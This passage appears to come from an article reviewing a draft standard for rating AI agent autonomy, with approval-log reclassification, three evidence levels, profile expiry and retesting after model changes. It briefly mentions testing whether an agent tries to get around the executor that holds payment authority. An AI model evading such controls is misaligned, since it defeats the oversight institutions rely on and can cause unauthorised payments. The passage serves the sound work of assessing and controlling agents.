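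Under the draft, an agent's autonomy level depends on what happens in practice. At T2, a person approves every important action. If reviewers appear from the approval log to accept everything by reflex, the agent is reclassified as T3, which means it handles the whole task and asks for help only when needed.

The evidence has three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the claim's four parts has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of these. If an independent assessor has tested the permitted actions but the institution has only described its controls, the profile is Level 1. Failing a critical condition also blocks the profile, however good the average result. For the invoice agent,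 one payment to an unapproved account could count as such a failure.

A profile expires after a set period (one month in the draft's examples), or earlier if something important changes, such as the model, its tools or its controls. This rule is sensible, but retesting could be expensive if each new model needed 30,000 trials. The draft does not specify how often to repeat a test or which changes need only partial retesting. It also contains no results from real deployments, so it is too early to know whether a good profile predicts fewer losses.

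Keeping authority outside the model should reduce the amount of retesting needed when the model changes. A new model doesn't change the code that compares €9,200 with €10,000, so the platform needn't retest that code. It must still repeat the tests that involve the agent, including attempts to get around the executor, because a more capable model may find a route that the old one missed.
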